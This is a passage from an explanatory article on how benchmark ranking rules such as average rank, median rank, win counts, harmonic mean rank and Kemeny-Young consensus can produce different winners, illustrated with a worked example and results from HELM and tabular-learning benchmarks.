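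Average rank violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two methods should not depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most demanding condition in Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. The Borda count, mean win rate and Elo also violate it, because they return the same order as average rank. The plain mean score satisfies it, since each method's mean depends only on its own scores.

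Letting other methods affect the comparison of A and B has some merit, because methods that score between the two allow average rank to reflect part of the size of the difference. B beats A by 3 and 4 points on datasets 4 and 5, while A beats B by only 2, 2 and 1 points on the other three. Average rank places B ahead of A, as the mean score does, only when E and F are in the table. But this effect depends on which methods are included, so a gap of 3 points can count as one place or ten.

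Someone may also have an interest in who enters. Benavoli and colleagues describe a researcher who proposes a new method and compares it with an existing one, but also includes *k* weaker variants of the new method. Suppose that the variants come right behind the new method on every dataset. Where the existing method wins, it gains a single place over the new one. Where the new method wins, the variants also finish ahead of the existing method, and the new method gains *k* + 1 places. If the new method wins on a share *p* of the datasets, it has the better average rank whenever

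$$p > \frac{1}{k+2}$$

The new method has to win on more than half of the datasets if it has no variants in the comparison, but only on more than 20% if it has three. Including variants isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because papers routinely test reduced versions of a new method to show which of its parts matter. Gordienko and colleagues found mean win rate harder than other rules to game by training on the benchmark's own data, but they assumed a fixed set of competitors. A sensible precaution is to leave the variants out of the table used for the overall ranking.

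### Significance that depends on the other methods

The Nemenyi test uses the same average ranks, so its result for any two methods also depends on which other methods are compared. Benavoli and colleagues call such tests mean-ranks tests and show this dependence with an invented comparison on 20 datasets, using different methods from those in the worked example.

| Method | Score on datasets 1–10 | Score on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
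|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

A and B are mirror images. They have the same mean, each wins on ten datasets, and a test that looks at these two alone finds no evidence of a difference (a p-value of 1). Beside C, D and E, however, their average ranks are 1.5 places apart. The critical difference is about 1.4, so the test declares A and B significantly different. The other three methods finish between A and B on the first ten datasets, where B wins, but never on the last ten, where A wins. (Benavoli and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold than Nemenyi's, which makes no difference here.)

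The mean-ranks test can also miss a real difference. In a second example, A and B have normally distributed scores with means of 0 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so B is better. The sign test, which only counts how often one method beats the other, detects this in 94% of simulated comparisons on 20 datasets. When three much stronger methods join the comparison, the mean-ranks test detects it in 4.6%. The strong methods almost never finish between A and B, so the gap between A's and B's average ranks stays about the same, but the critical difference grows with the number of methods. With five methods and 20 datasets, it is 0.98 places even without a correction for multiple comparisons, and B can reach that only by beating A on all 20.

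Their third example uses real results from seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared hidden naive Bayes with ordinary naive Bayes, a simpler relative, in every pool that included two of the other five classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of the ten pools. The two classifiers' average ranks differed by 0.76 in one pool and 0.61 in another, and the threshold for significance was about 0.66 in both. When the pools included three of the other classifiers instead of two, the difference was significant in nine out of ten. Only four of the 21 pairs of classifiers had a verdict that changed with the pool.

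In these examples, the significance of a difference changes, but the method that a benchmark would put first does not. Hidden naive Bayes had the better average rank in both pools just mentioned. A study's ranking can therefore be stable even when its findings of significance are not, which matters because many papers base their claims on significant differences.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the mean-ranks test with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a correction for the number of pairs. Both tests use only the results of the two methods being compared. The Wilcoxon test sorts the datasets by the size of the difference between the two methods and gives larger differences more weight. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, it gives a p-value of 0.0002 whichever other methods are in the pool, far below the 0.0042 required with four methods. It detects differences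 more easily than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. It also compares the sizes of differences across datasets, which brings back some of the comparability problem that ranks avoid.

Another objection is that the critical difference assumes every ordering of the methods is equally likely, but researchers use it only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption.

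### How easily a new method changes the order

*Beyond Arrow* also reports how adding a model changes the order of other language models on real data. Gordienko, Jansen and their co-authors used HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models separately by accuracy, running time and output length, and averaged the three ranks. They then added one more model and recalculated the ranks and averages. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 models.

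In high-school world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 other models. Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's running-time rank by one place but not GPT-3.5's.

The rate of 44 in 57 is probably a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks over many datasets. Here each model's average rank is taken over three metrics rather than over datasets. With only three ranks to average, many models are tied or nearly tied, and a difference of one place can decide their order. Accuracy and speed also tend to favour different models. Finally, a subject counted if the order changed in any one of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 models.

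Adding a method to a benchmark changes the rank gap between two existing methods only on datasets where the new method finishes between them, and by one place each time. This helps the trailing method only on datasets where it beats the leader, so one new method can't reverse a lead in average rank that is larger than the share of such datasets. In the worked example, A trails B by 0.4 but beats it on 60% of the datasets, so one new method can be enough. A seventh method with scores of 88.5, 78.5, 73.5, 60 and 70 would leave A's average rank at 2.8 and worsen B's to 3.0, making A the winner.

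Large benchmarks can be quite stable in practice. *fev-bench* recalculated its win rates after removing Moirai-2.0, one of its 21 models. The win rates of the other 11 models it lists moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and their order stayed the same. This is only one removal, and Moirai-2.0 was a mid-table model. But with 100 tasks, removing it would have reversed two closely ranked models only if it had finished between them far more often with one of them ahead than with the other ahead.

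The limit on how much a new method can affect the ranking also helps to explain a trade-off that Zhang and Hardt found between a benchmark's diversity and its stability. Diversity is how much the order of the models varies between tasks, and stability is how little the overall ranking changes in response to changes that should be irrelevant. If A beats B on every dataset, no set of competitors can put B ahead on average rank. But when B wins on some datasets, adding methods that finish between the two on those datasets can put B ahead.

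A new task that ranks the models exactly as the existing ones do adds little information, so benchmark designers have good reason to look for tasks that rank them differently. But the more the rankings differ between tasks, the more the overall ranking depends on which models are included.

### HELM's change from win rates to mean scores

HELM's original leaderboard was one of the best-known uses of mean win rate, but HELM switched to mean scores in 2025. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, picks the best model on its *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (2025) by the highest mean score over seven benchmarks. It does the same over five tasks on its leaderboard for long documents, from September 2025. HELM is no longer in active development and entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

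Mean scores are more practical than win rates for a leaderboard that keeps adding models, because published means stay the same when a new model arrives. Win rates change each time, so those from different months aren't comparable. Unlike a win rate, however, a mean score gives more weight to tasks on which the models' scores differ widely. On the long-document leaderboard, scores range from 0.56 to 0.88 on one question-answering task but only from 0.11 to 0.176 on the summarisation task.

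Stanford CRFM published the task scores for the long-document leaderboard, so the average ranks of its 11 models can also be calculated. The table shows the top five, with each model's overall place in brackets.

| Model | Mean score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1) | 1.8 (1) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2) | 4.5 (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3) | 4.0 (3) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4) | 4.3 (4) |
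| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5) | 3.8 (2) |

Both rules give the same winner and the same top five models, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Maverick scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks. On one of them, multiple-choice questions about novels, its lead of 0.07 puts it five and a half places ahead, because many models have similar scores on that task. GPT-4.1 mini's largest lead, 0.09 on a task that requires combining facts from several passages, puts it only three and a half places ahead.

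Neither order of these four models is very secure. Each task had only 100 test cases, so the lead of 0.07 amounts to seven test cases. Average rank also depends on which other models are included. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is seventh by mean score, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second with an average rank of 3.8.

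## Ranking by median rank or by number of wins

Every one of a method's positions counts towards its average rank, but only the middle one decides its median rank. Sort the method's positions over the *m* datasets from best to worst, so that $r_{i,(k)}$ is the *k*-th best, and take

$$\tilde{r}_i = \begin{cases} r_{i,((m+1)/2)} & \text{if } m \text{ is odd} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_{i,(m/2)} + r_{i,(m/2+1)}\big) & \text{if } m \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

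The method with the lowest median rank comes first. In the worked example this is C, although C is last on two of the five datasets and third by average rank.

| Method | Positions, best to worst | Median rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | **2.4** |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 6, 6 | **2** | 3.4 |
| D | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| E | 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
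| F | 3, 3, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

(Some papers, including Matteucci and colleagues, use "median ranking" for the Kemeny ranking, a different rule that looks for the ordering with the fewest contradictions to the individual datasets.)

### What the median leaves out

C's median rank of 2 means that C came second or better on at least three of the five datasets, but it doesn't show how badly C did on the other two. If C had come third on datasets 4 and 5 instead of last, its median rank would be the same. The median doesn't show how good a method's best results were either. B would still have a median rank of 3 if its two first places had been third places.

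A also scores higher than C on four of the five datasets, yet C has the better median rank. This can happen because the median rank, like the median score, compares results from different datasets. A's median rank is its third place on dataset 3, while C's is its second place on datasets 1 and 2, where A is first.

The advantage of the median rank is that a few failures do not affect it. Suppose that B had crashed on dataset 4 and placed sixth there instead of first. Its average rank would worsen from 2.4 to 3.4, and B would drop from first to third, behind A (2.6) and C (3.2), but all six median ranks would stay the same. This stability is useful if a fault in the benchmark's own code caused the crash. But if B really does crash on one dataset in five, a user would probably want the ranking to reflect that.

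A method that comes first on more than half of the datasets always has a median rank of 1, because its first places cover the middle position or positions in the sorted list of its ranks. Without ties, no other method can have that many first places, so it is the only one with a median rank of 1. It can still lose on average rank. If we remove C and D from the worked example, A comes first on datasets 1 to 3 and last on datasets 4 and 5. Its median rank is 1, but its average rank of 2.2 is worse than B's 1.6, because B never finishes below second.

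### Ties and jumps

If no scores are tied, the median rank is a whole number over an odd number of datasets and a multiple of one half over an even number. Six methods on five datasets can therefore have only six different median ranks, compared with 26 different average ranks. Adding datasets allows finer differences in average rank but not in median rank, so methods can still tie on median rank in large benchmarks.

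McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, reported the average and median ranks of 19 algorithms on 98 datasets. Twelve algorithms share their median rank with at least one other, while only two have the same average rank to two decimal places. The top three are the same under both rules. ResNet, a neural network, is fourth by average rank (7.65) but in a three-way tie for seventh by median rank (8). CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, has the best median rank (4) but came 18th on at least one dataset.

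A single new dataset can also change a median rank substantially. Suppose we add a sixth dataset to the worked example, on which the order is B, A, D, E, F, C. C's two middle ranks become 2 and 6, so its median rank goes from 2 to 4, and C drops from first to a tie for third with D, behind B (2) and A (2.5). C's average rank only goes from 3.4 to 3.8.

One new dataset can change an average rank by at most (*n* − 1)/(*m* + 1) places, where *n* is the number of methods, and this limit shrinks as the number of datasets grows. A median rank can change by half the gap between neighbouring ranks in the middle of the sorted list, regardless of the number of datasets. In a large benchmark that gap is usually 0 or 1, so big jumps are mostly a problem for small benchmarks and for methods like C that do very well on about half of the datasets and very badly on the rest. Median scores can jump for the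 same reason. In the survival study that Nießl and colleagues re-analysed, switching from the mean score to the median score changed the ranking more than any other single switch.

### Who ranks by the median, and why

Benchmark authors use the median rank less often than the mean rank, according to Nießl and colleagues. Their example of a study that uses it is *Where are we now?* (Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore, 2018), which compared 15 regression methods on 94 datasets. EPLEX-1M, which evolves mathematical formulas by trial and selection, did best on test data. Its median rank was 3 there and 5 on the training data, which Orzechowski and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises well.

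They ran each method ten times per dataset, with a different random split into training and test data each time, and took the median score so that the result wouldn't depend on any one split. They give no reason for then taking the median over datasets. The same argument doesn't apply there, because an unlucky split is noise, while a dataset on which a method does badly may be just the kind of data a reader has. They tested the differences between methods with a Friedman test, which uses rank sums, so the test and the median ranks don't measure quite the same thing. The test found no significant difference between EPLEX-1M and the next three methods.

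### Counting first places

Another rule counts the datasets on which each method comes first. In the worked example, A and B have two first places each, C has one, and the others have none. This rule ties E with F, although E scores higher on every dataset. Matteucci and colleagues note that it tends to leave many methods tied as best, with few distinct ranks below them. They also tried the reverse, which favours the methods that come last least often. In the worked example, F comes last three times and C twice, so the reverse rule leaves A, B, D and E tied for first.

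A method's number of first places, divided by the number of datasets, estimates how likely the method is to be the best on a new dataset. Painsky considers this the most relevant quantity. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (2014), call it the probability of achieving the maximum accuracy, or PAMA. They compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. A neural network called an extreme learning machine had the highest PAMA, 13.2%, but was sixth by average rank. The classifier with the best average rank, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), had a PAMA of 9.9%.

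These percentages correspond to 16 and 12 datasets, so a few close results could reverse the order. Ties also affect the counts, because each joint winner gets full credit. The PAMA values of the top 20 classifiers alone add up to 133%, so many datasets had several joint winners.

Benchmarks of tabular methods still report PAMA, usually next to average rank. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024), which covers 300 datasets, reports it because poor results on a few datasets can have too much influence on an average. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, was the best on 5.3% of the paper's two-class datasets despite its poor average rank. Fewer than ten of the 30 or more methods accounted for the best result on at least 80% of the datasets, which makes them a practical shortlist for someone with time to try several.

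PAMA is much less useful for choosing a single method. In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025), TabPFN v2 had the highest PAMA across 261 datasets, 25.06% against 13.73% for the runner-up, but another method did better on about three quarters of them, and PAMA doesn't measure by how much. *TabSwift* (2026), which introduces another pretrained tabular model, argues that the model's high share of first places shows that its average rank results from consistent performance across many datasets. That seems too strong, since a method can often come first and still do badly elsewhere, as the extreme learning machine did.

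A single first place means little, because 18 of the 19 algorithms in the results from McElfresh and colleagues came first at least once, including a nearest-neighbour method with an average rank of 13.69. Erickson and colleagues nevertheless consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one TabArena dataset. This is a reasonable way to encourage variety, but it is a low bar for a benchmark with 51 datasets.

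### How near-copies split the wins

Suppose someone adds a near-copy of A to the worked example, with an accuracy 0.5 points higher than A's on dataset 1 and 0.5 points lower on the other four. The copy takes first place on dataset 1, and A keeps only dataset 2. B still has two first places and is now the sole winner. Voting theorists call this vote splitting, because two similar candidates divide the support either would have had alone.

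Average rank reacts in the opposite way, as in Benavoli and colleagues' example of a researcher who adds variants of a new method. Here the copy moves A from second place to a tie for first with B, each with an average rank of 3.0. Variants that help a method under average rank can therefore hurt it under a count of first places.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' study may contain a real case. The random forests ranked first and second by average rank differ mainly in their random seeds. The second has a PAMA of 5.8%, and together they have 15.7%, more than the extreme learning machine's 13.2%. The combined figure is an upper limit because it counts twice any dataset on which the two forests tied for first.

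TabArena is also prone to this, because it includes most models in up to three versions: with default settings, after tuning, and as an ensemble of several tuned settings. CatBoost's ensemble version is fourth by average rank but has no wins, while its default and tuned versions have two each. Adding up the wins of all versions of a model, or including only one version of each, would make the counts easier to interpret.

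### Counting results close to the best

A more forgiving rule counts the datasets on which a method comes within a set margin of the best score. For a threshold θ between 0 and 1, method *i* gets

$$C_i(\theta) = \big|\{\,d : s_{i,d} \ge \theta \cdot \max_j s_{j,d}\,\}\big|$$

With θ = 1 this is the number of first places. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues use θ = 0.95 because PAMA doesn't count datasets where a method comes very close to the best. On this measure the random forest leads, with 71.1% of the datasets, and the extreme learning machine falls to eleventh, with 60.3%. They conclude that the extreme learning machine is less stable, but its average accuracy equals the random forest's at 82.0%. That average leaves out datasets on which a classifier failed to run, so failed runs may explain part of the difference.

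Near-copies do much less harm here, because two methods with almost the same score can both count as close to the best. The weakness is that someone has to choose the margin. In the worked example, small changes to it are enough to change the winner:

| Threshold | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% of the best score | 4 | 4 | 3 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| 95% | **4** | **4** | 3 | **4** | **4** | 2 |
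| 97% | 2 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 | **3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100% (first places) | **2** | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D wins when the margin for counting as close is wide, because it is never far from the best, while C wins when the margin is narrow, because it is either very close to the best or far behind. A fixed percentage also means different things on easy and hard datasets. If the best accuracy is 99%, a method with 94.1% still counts as close, although it makes almost six times as many errors.

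Nießl and colleagues rank methods by number of first places and use the margin only to break ties, by counting results within 5% of the best. In the worked example, A and B would still be tied, with four such results each. Nießl and colleagues also mention a study that counts top-three finishes, a rule that would put B first with four.

### Harmonic mean rank

The harmonic mean rank takes every position into account but gives much more weight to the best ones:

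$$h_i = \frac{m}{\sum_{d=1}^{m} 1/r_{i,d}}$$

Ranking methods by the harmonic mean of their ranks gives the same order as awarding 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and adding up the points. Moving from second to first adds half a point, while moving from sixth to second adds only a third. In the worked example, B comes first with a harmonic mean of 1.71, followed by A (1.80), C (2.14), E (3.13), D (3.45) and F (4.29). D and E have the same average rank, but E is ahead here because it has two second places and D has only one.

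Erickson and colleagues include this measure in TabArena because it favors methods that do very well on some datasets and badly on others over methods with middling results everywhere. They expect the uneven methods to be more useful in combination with others. This is a good argument for users who will build an ensemble or try several methods, but a poor one for users who will run a single method without checking it.

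The choice of ranking rule makes a large difference to TabPFN v2. Its ensemble version has the best harmonic mean rank on TabArena (3.1) and the most wins (11 of 51), but is only 11th by average rank (14.9). The leader by average rank, the ensemble version of a neural network called RealMLP, has a single win and is fifth by harmonic mean rank. Much of this difference comes from how missing results were handled. TabPFN v2 can't handle large datasets, and on the 18 where it couldn't run, Erickson and colleagues gave it the scores of an untuned random forest. Those 18 poor positions, which matter little to someone with a small dataset, count in full towards its average rank but barely affect its harmonic mean rank.

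## Kemeny-Young consensus ranking

Kemeny-Young consensus compares whole orderings of the methods and returns the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on individual datasets. Mean score, average rank and median rank instead give each method a number and sort the methods by it. John Kemeny proposed the Kemeny-Young rule in 1959, and Peyton Young later helped to show which properties distinguish it from all other rules.

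1. For each pair of methods, count the datasets on which each of the two scores higher.
2. Take an ordering of all the methods. For each pair in it, count the datasets on which the lower-placed method scored higher, and add up these contradictions over all pairs.
3. Do this for every possible ordering and keep the one with the smallest total.

If $n_{ji}$ is the number of datasets on which *j* scores higher than *i*, the total for an ordering π is

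$$K(\pi) = \sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } \pi} n_{ji}$$

For the worked example, the first step gives the table below. Each entry is the number of datasets on which the row method beats the column method.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 |
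| F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

Each method's Borda points are the sum of its row, so average rank and the Kemeny ranking use the same counts. Average rank uses only the row totals, while the Kemeny ranking depends on the individual entries. B has the highest total because it beats E and F on all five datasets.

Method X beats method Y by pairwise majority if X outscores Y on more datasets than Y outscores X. A method that beats every other method is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should win an election. Here, A is the Condorcet winner, beating C 4–1 and each of the other methods 3–2.

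A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. If an ordering placed another method directly above the winner, swapping the two would reduce the number of contradictions without affecting any other pair, so that ordering couldn't have been the best one.

Finding the ordering with the fewest contradictions doesn't require checking all 720 possible orderings of the six methods in this example. A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two, so any ordering contradicts at least two datasets on that pair. Adding up the smaller count for all 15 pairs gives 22, so every ordering has at least 22 contradictions. The ordering A, C, B, D, E, F has 22 because it follows the majority on every pair. Every other ordering goes against at least one majority and has more. For example, B, A, C, D, E, F has 24 because it puts B above A and C, which each beat B 3–2.

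Datasets 1 and 2 have no contradictions because their ranking is identical to the Kemeny ranking. Dataset 3 has three contradictions, dataset 4 has nine and dataset 5 has ten.

### Four rules, four winners

The four rules now have four different winners on the same score table.

| Rule | Winner | Full ranking | What decides first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | D | D, B, A, E, F, C | D's lead of at least 20 points over all but C on dataset 3 |
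| Average rank | B | B, A, C, D = E, F | B's five wins each over E and F |
| Median rank | C | C, A = B, D, E, F | C's three places in the top two |
| Kemeny | A | A, C, B, D, E, F | A's majority over every other method |

A wins narrowly. Four of its five majorities are 3–2, so reversing the result on one dataset would overturn any one of them. Like every ordinal rule, the Kemeny ranking also ignores the size of score differences.

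### Three ways to measure distance

The three ordinal rules are more alike than they appear in the table. Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe a general approach that chooses as the consensus the ranking with the smallest total distance to the rankings on the individual tasks, where different distance measures give different rules.

If the distance is the sum of squared differences in position, the result is the ranking by average rank. To see why, let $\pi_i$ be the position of method *i* in the consensus ranking and expand the square:

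$$\sum_{d}\sum_{i} (\pi_i - r_{i,d})^2 = \sum_{d}\sum_{i} \left(\pi_i^2 + r_{i,d}^2\right) - 2\sum_i \pi_i R_i$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every ordering without ties, because the positions are always the numbers from 1 to *n*. Only the last sum varies, and it is largest when the methods are ordered from smallest to largest rank sum $R_i$.

The result is the Kemeny ranking if the distance is the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order.

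Median rank is less closely connected to the third distance, Spearman's footrule, which adds up absolute differences in position. For a single method, the position with the smallest total difference from its ranks is its median rank. But two methods can't occupy the same position, so an ordering can't always place every method at its median rank. In the worked example, C's median rank is 2, A and B both have 3, and no method has 1. The smallest possible total is 38, and two orderings reach it: A, C, B, D, E, F and B, C, A, D, E, F. Both put C second, at its median rank, whereas ranking by median rank puts C first. Any ordering with C first has a total of at least 40, so ranking by median rank doesn't minimise this distance.

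The table gives the three totals for the rankings from all four rules, with ties in alphabetical order and the smallest possible totals in bold.

| Ordering | Squared differences | Absolute differences | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, A, E, F, C (mean score) | 144 | 54 | 31 |
| B, A, C, D, E, F (average rank) | **98** | 40 | 24 |
| C, A, B, D, E, F (median rank) | 118 | 40 | 25 |
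| A, C, B, D, E, F (Kemeny) | 112 | **38** | **22** |

Average rank and Kemeny disagree about A and B because ordering by average rank minimizes the total squared change in position, which gives large moves more weight. The Kemeny ranking puts A first, although A came fourth on dataset 4 and fifth on dataset 5. Those moves of three and four places add 9 and 16 to the squared total. Putting B first requires moves of at most three places.

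### Why papers call it the median ranking

The name "median ranking" comes from an analogy with numbers. A median of a set of numbers minimises the total distance to them, and the mean minimises the total squared distance. Kemeny applied both ideas to orderings, as Young and Levenglick (1977) recount in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*. His median ranking minimises the sum of the Kendall distances to the individual rankings, and his mean ranking minimises the sum of the squared distances. He left open which to use. Young and Levenglick prefer the median because it always puts a Condorcet winner first, which the mean does not always do.

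In the worked example, the distances from A, C, B, D, E, F to the five datasets are 0, 0, 3, 9 and 10, and their squares add up to 190. For B, A, C, D, E, F the distances are 2, 2, 5, 7 and 8, and their squares add up to 146. So A, C, B, D, E, F can't be Kemeny's mean ranking. Kemeny's mean ranking can also differ from the ranking by average rank, because it is based on squared Kendall distances and average rank is based on squared differences in position.

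Algorithms specialists still call Kemeny rankings medians, for example in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem* (2025), so a reader who sees only "median ranking" in a paper can't tell whether A or C would win on our table.

### Majority cycles

The example was easy because the majorities fit together into one ordering, which isn't always the case. If B had scored 74.5 on dataset 3 instead of 73, just above A's 74, then B would beat A by 3–2, while A would still beat C by 4–1 and C would still beat B by 3–2. No ordering would respect all three majorities, and there would be no Condorcet winner.

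The Kemeny rule resolves such a cycle by overruling the majorities that cost least. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the number of contradictions into two parts:

$$K(\pi) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} \min(n_{ij}, n_{ji}) + \sum_{\substack{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } \pi \\ n_{ji} > n_{ij}}} (n_{ji} - n_{ij})$$

The first sum is the same for all orderings, so the rule only has to minimise the second, the total margin of the overruled majorities. With B's higher score, the first sum is still 22. Overruling B's majority over A or C's majority over B adds 1 contradiction, while overruling A's majority over C adds 3. The orderings (A, C, B, D, E, F) and (B, A, C, D, E, F) therefore tie at the minimum of 23 contradictions, but have different winners.

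Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM's MMLU results, treating performance metrics rather than datasets as voters. On the formal logic subject, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Each majority is 2–1, so three orderings tie under Kemeny-Young, each contradicting four of the metrics' pairwise comparisons, and each model comes first in one of them. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

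Like the reversals in average rank they found in the same data, that figure is weak evidence about benchmarks in which the datasets are the voters. A subject counted if the search found even one cycle among many combinations of models and metrics. The same paper gives conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at a single point and falls with distance on either side. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of model sets and metric sets that the paper tested.

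### Several optimal rankings

Ties between methods can produce many optimal rankings even without a cycle. If we leave dataset 1 out of the worked example, ten of the 15 pairs are tied 2–2. The other five have majorities, which favor A over C, B over each of D, E and F, and E over F. All 45 orderings that respect these majorities are optimal, 30 with B first and 15 with A first.

A solver normally returns only one of the optimal orderings, so there may be a tie for first place even when a study reports a single Kemeny ranking. One can check by forcing a different method into first place and solving again. If the minimum number of contradictions stays the same, the data don't determine the winner. With an odd number of datasets and no tied scores, two methods can't beat each other on the same number of datasets, but cycles can still cause ties in the ranking.

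### The Young-Levenglick theorem

The main theoretical argument for the rule is Young and Levenglick's theorem that it is the only one with three properties. In their setting, a rule takes a set of rankings without ties and returns one or more consensus rankings. In terms of benchmarks, the properties are as follows.

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all methods alike, so exchanging the names of two methods in the table exchanges them in the result.
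- **Consistency.** If the rule returns the same ranking for two separate groups of datasets, it also returns that ranking for the two groups together. If it returns several rankings for each group, the result for the combined datasets is exactly the set of rankings that both groups share, provided they share any.
- **The Condorcet property.** If X beats Y by pairwise majority, no consensus ranking has Y directly above X. If X and Y are level and stand next to each other in a consensus ranking, swapping them gives another consensus ranking.

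Average rank is neutral and consistent, but it lacks the Condorcet property. In the worked example, it ranks B directly above A, although A beats B on three of the five datasets.

Colombo and colleagues cite the theorem when they recommend the Kemeny ranking for language-processing benchmarks, but they paraphrase it loosely. They describe neutrality as not depending on the order of the tasks, which is a different property. Their Condorcet property requires only that a Condorcet winner comes first, which follows from the original but is weaker. Most importantly, their version of consistency says that if one system ranks above another in both groups of tasks, it also does so in the overall ranking. A benchmark of three methods X, Y and Z on 15 datasets shows that the Kemeny ranking doesn't have that property. The middle columns give the number of datasets with each ranking.

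| Datasets | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y | X, Z, Y | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (10) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | X, Y, Z |
| Second group (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | X, Z, Y |
| All 15 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Z, X, Y |

X comes first in both groups, but Z comes first overall. In the first group, X beats Y 7–3, Y beats Z 7–3 and Z beats X 6–4. The Kemeny-Young ranking breaks this cycle by going against the smallest majority, Z over X. In the second group, X beats Z by only 3–2. Across the 15 datasets combined, Z beats both X and Y by 8–7 and is the Condorcet winner. This does not violate Young and Levenglick's consistency condition, because the two groups have different full rankings and the condition applies only when they share one.

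This could look very odd in a benchmark that reports a ranking for each category of data and another for all the data. Switching to another rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one wouldn't help, because Young and Levenglick also prove that no such rule can be consistent in its choice of winners once there are at least three candidates. Average rank is consistent, and it puts X first in both groups and overall. Choosing between Kemeny-Young and average rank therefore partly means deciding whether a method that wins every head-to-head comparison should rank above one that wins in every part of the benchmark.

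### How other methods affect the order

In the worked example, removing E and F changed the winner by average rank from B to A, but the Kemeny ranking of the remaining four methods stayed A, C, B, D. Removing any other methods wouldn't change the order of the rest either. When there are no cycles or tied pairs, as here, the Kemeny ranking places each method above every method it beats by majority, and each majority depends only on the two methods being compared.

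The Kemeny rule also protects against the inflated comparison that Benavoli and colleagues describe, in which including weaker variants of a new method helps it overtake an existing one by average rank. To rank above the existing method, the new one must beat it on more than half of the datasets, however many variants are included.

This protection can fail when the majorities form a cycle. In the first group of ten datasets above, the Kemeny ranking is X, Y, Z. If we remove Y, only Z's 6–4 majority over X remains, and Z moves ahead of X. The Kemeny ranking therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, say that it is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and consistency, which can't be right as stated. Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, more carefully characterises the rule using a slightly weaker version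 of the condition.

The weaker guarantee is that any block of consecutive methods in a Kemeny ranking is also in an optimal order when considered alone. If it weren't, we could rearrange the block and reduce the total disagreement without affecting any other pair. So the top half of a leaderboard stays in an optimal order if we drop the bottom half, but removing a method from the middle can make the order of the remaining methods suboptimal.

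Adding a method is also safer than under average rank when there is a Condorcet winner, which stays first unless the new method beats or ties it in a direct comparison. The seventh method, which made A overtake B by average rank, loses to A on all five datasets, so A stays first under Kemeny-Young.

### The Mallows model

Young distinguishes two reasons for combining rankings. One is to find a fair compromise between voters who want different things. The other assumes that there is a correct ranking and that voters differ because they perceive it imperfectly, so that the goal is to find the ranking most likely to be correct. The Mallows model, a probability model for rankings from 1957, makes the second idea precise:

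$$P(r) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(r, \pi_0)}}{Z}$$

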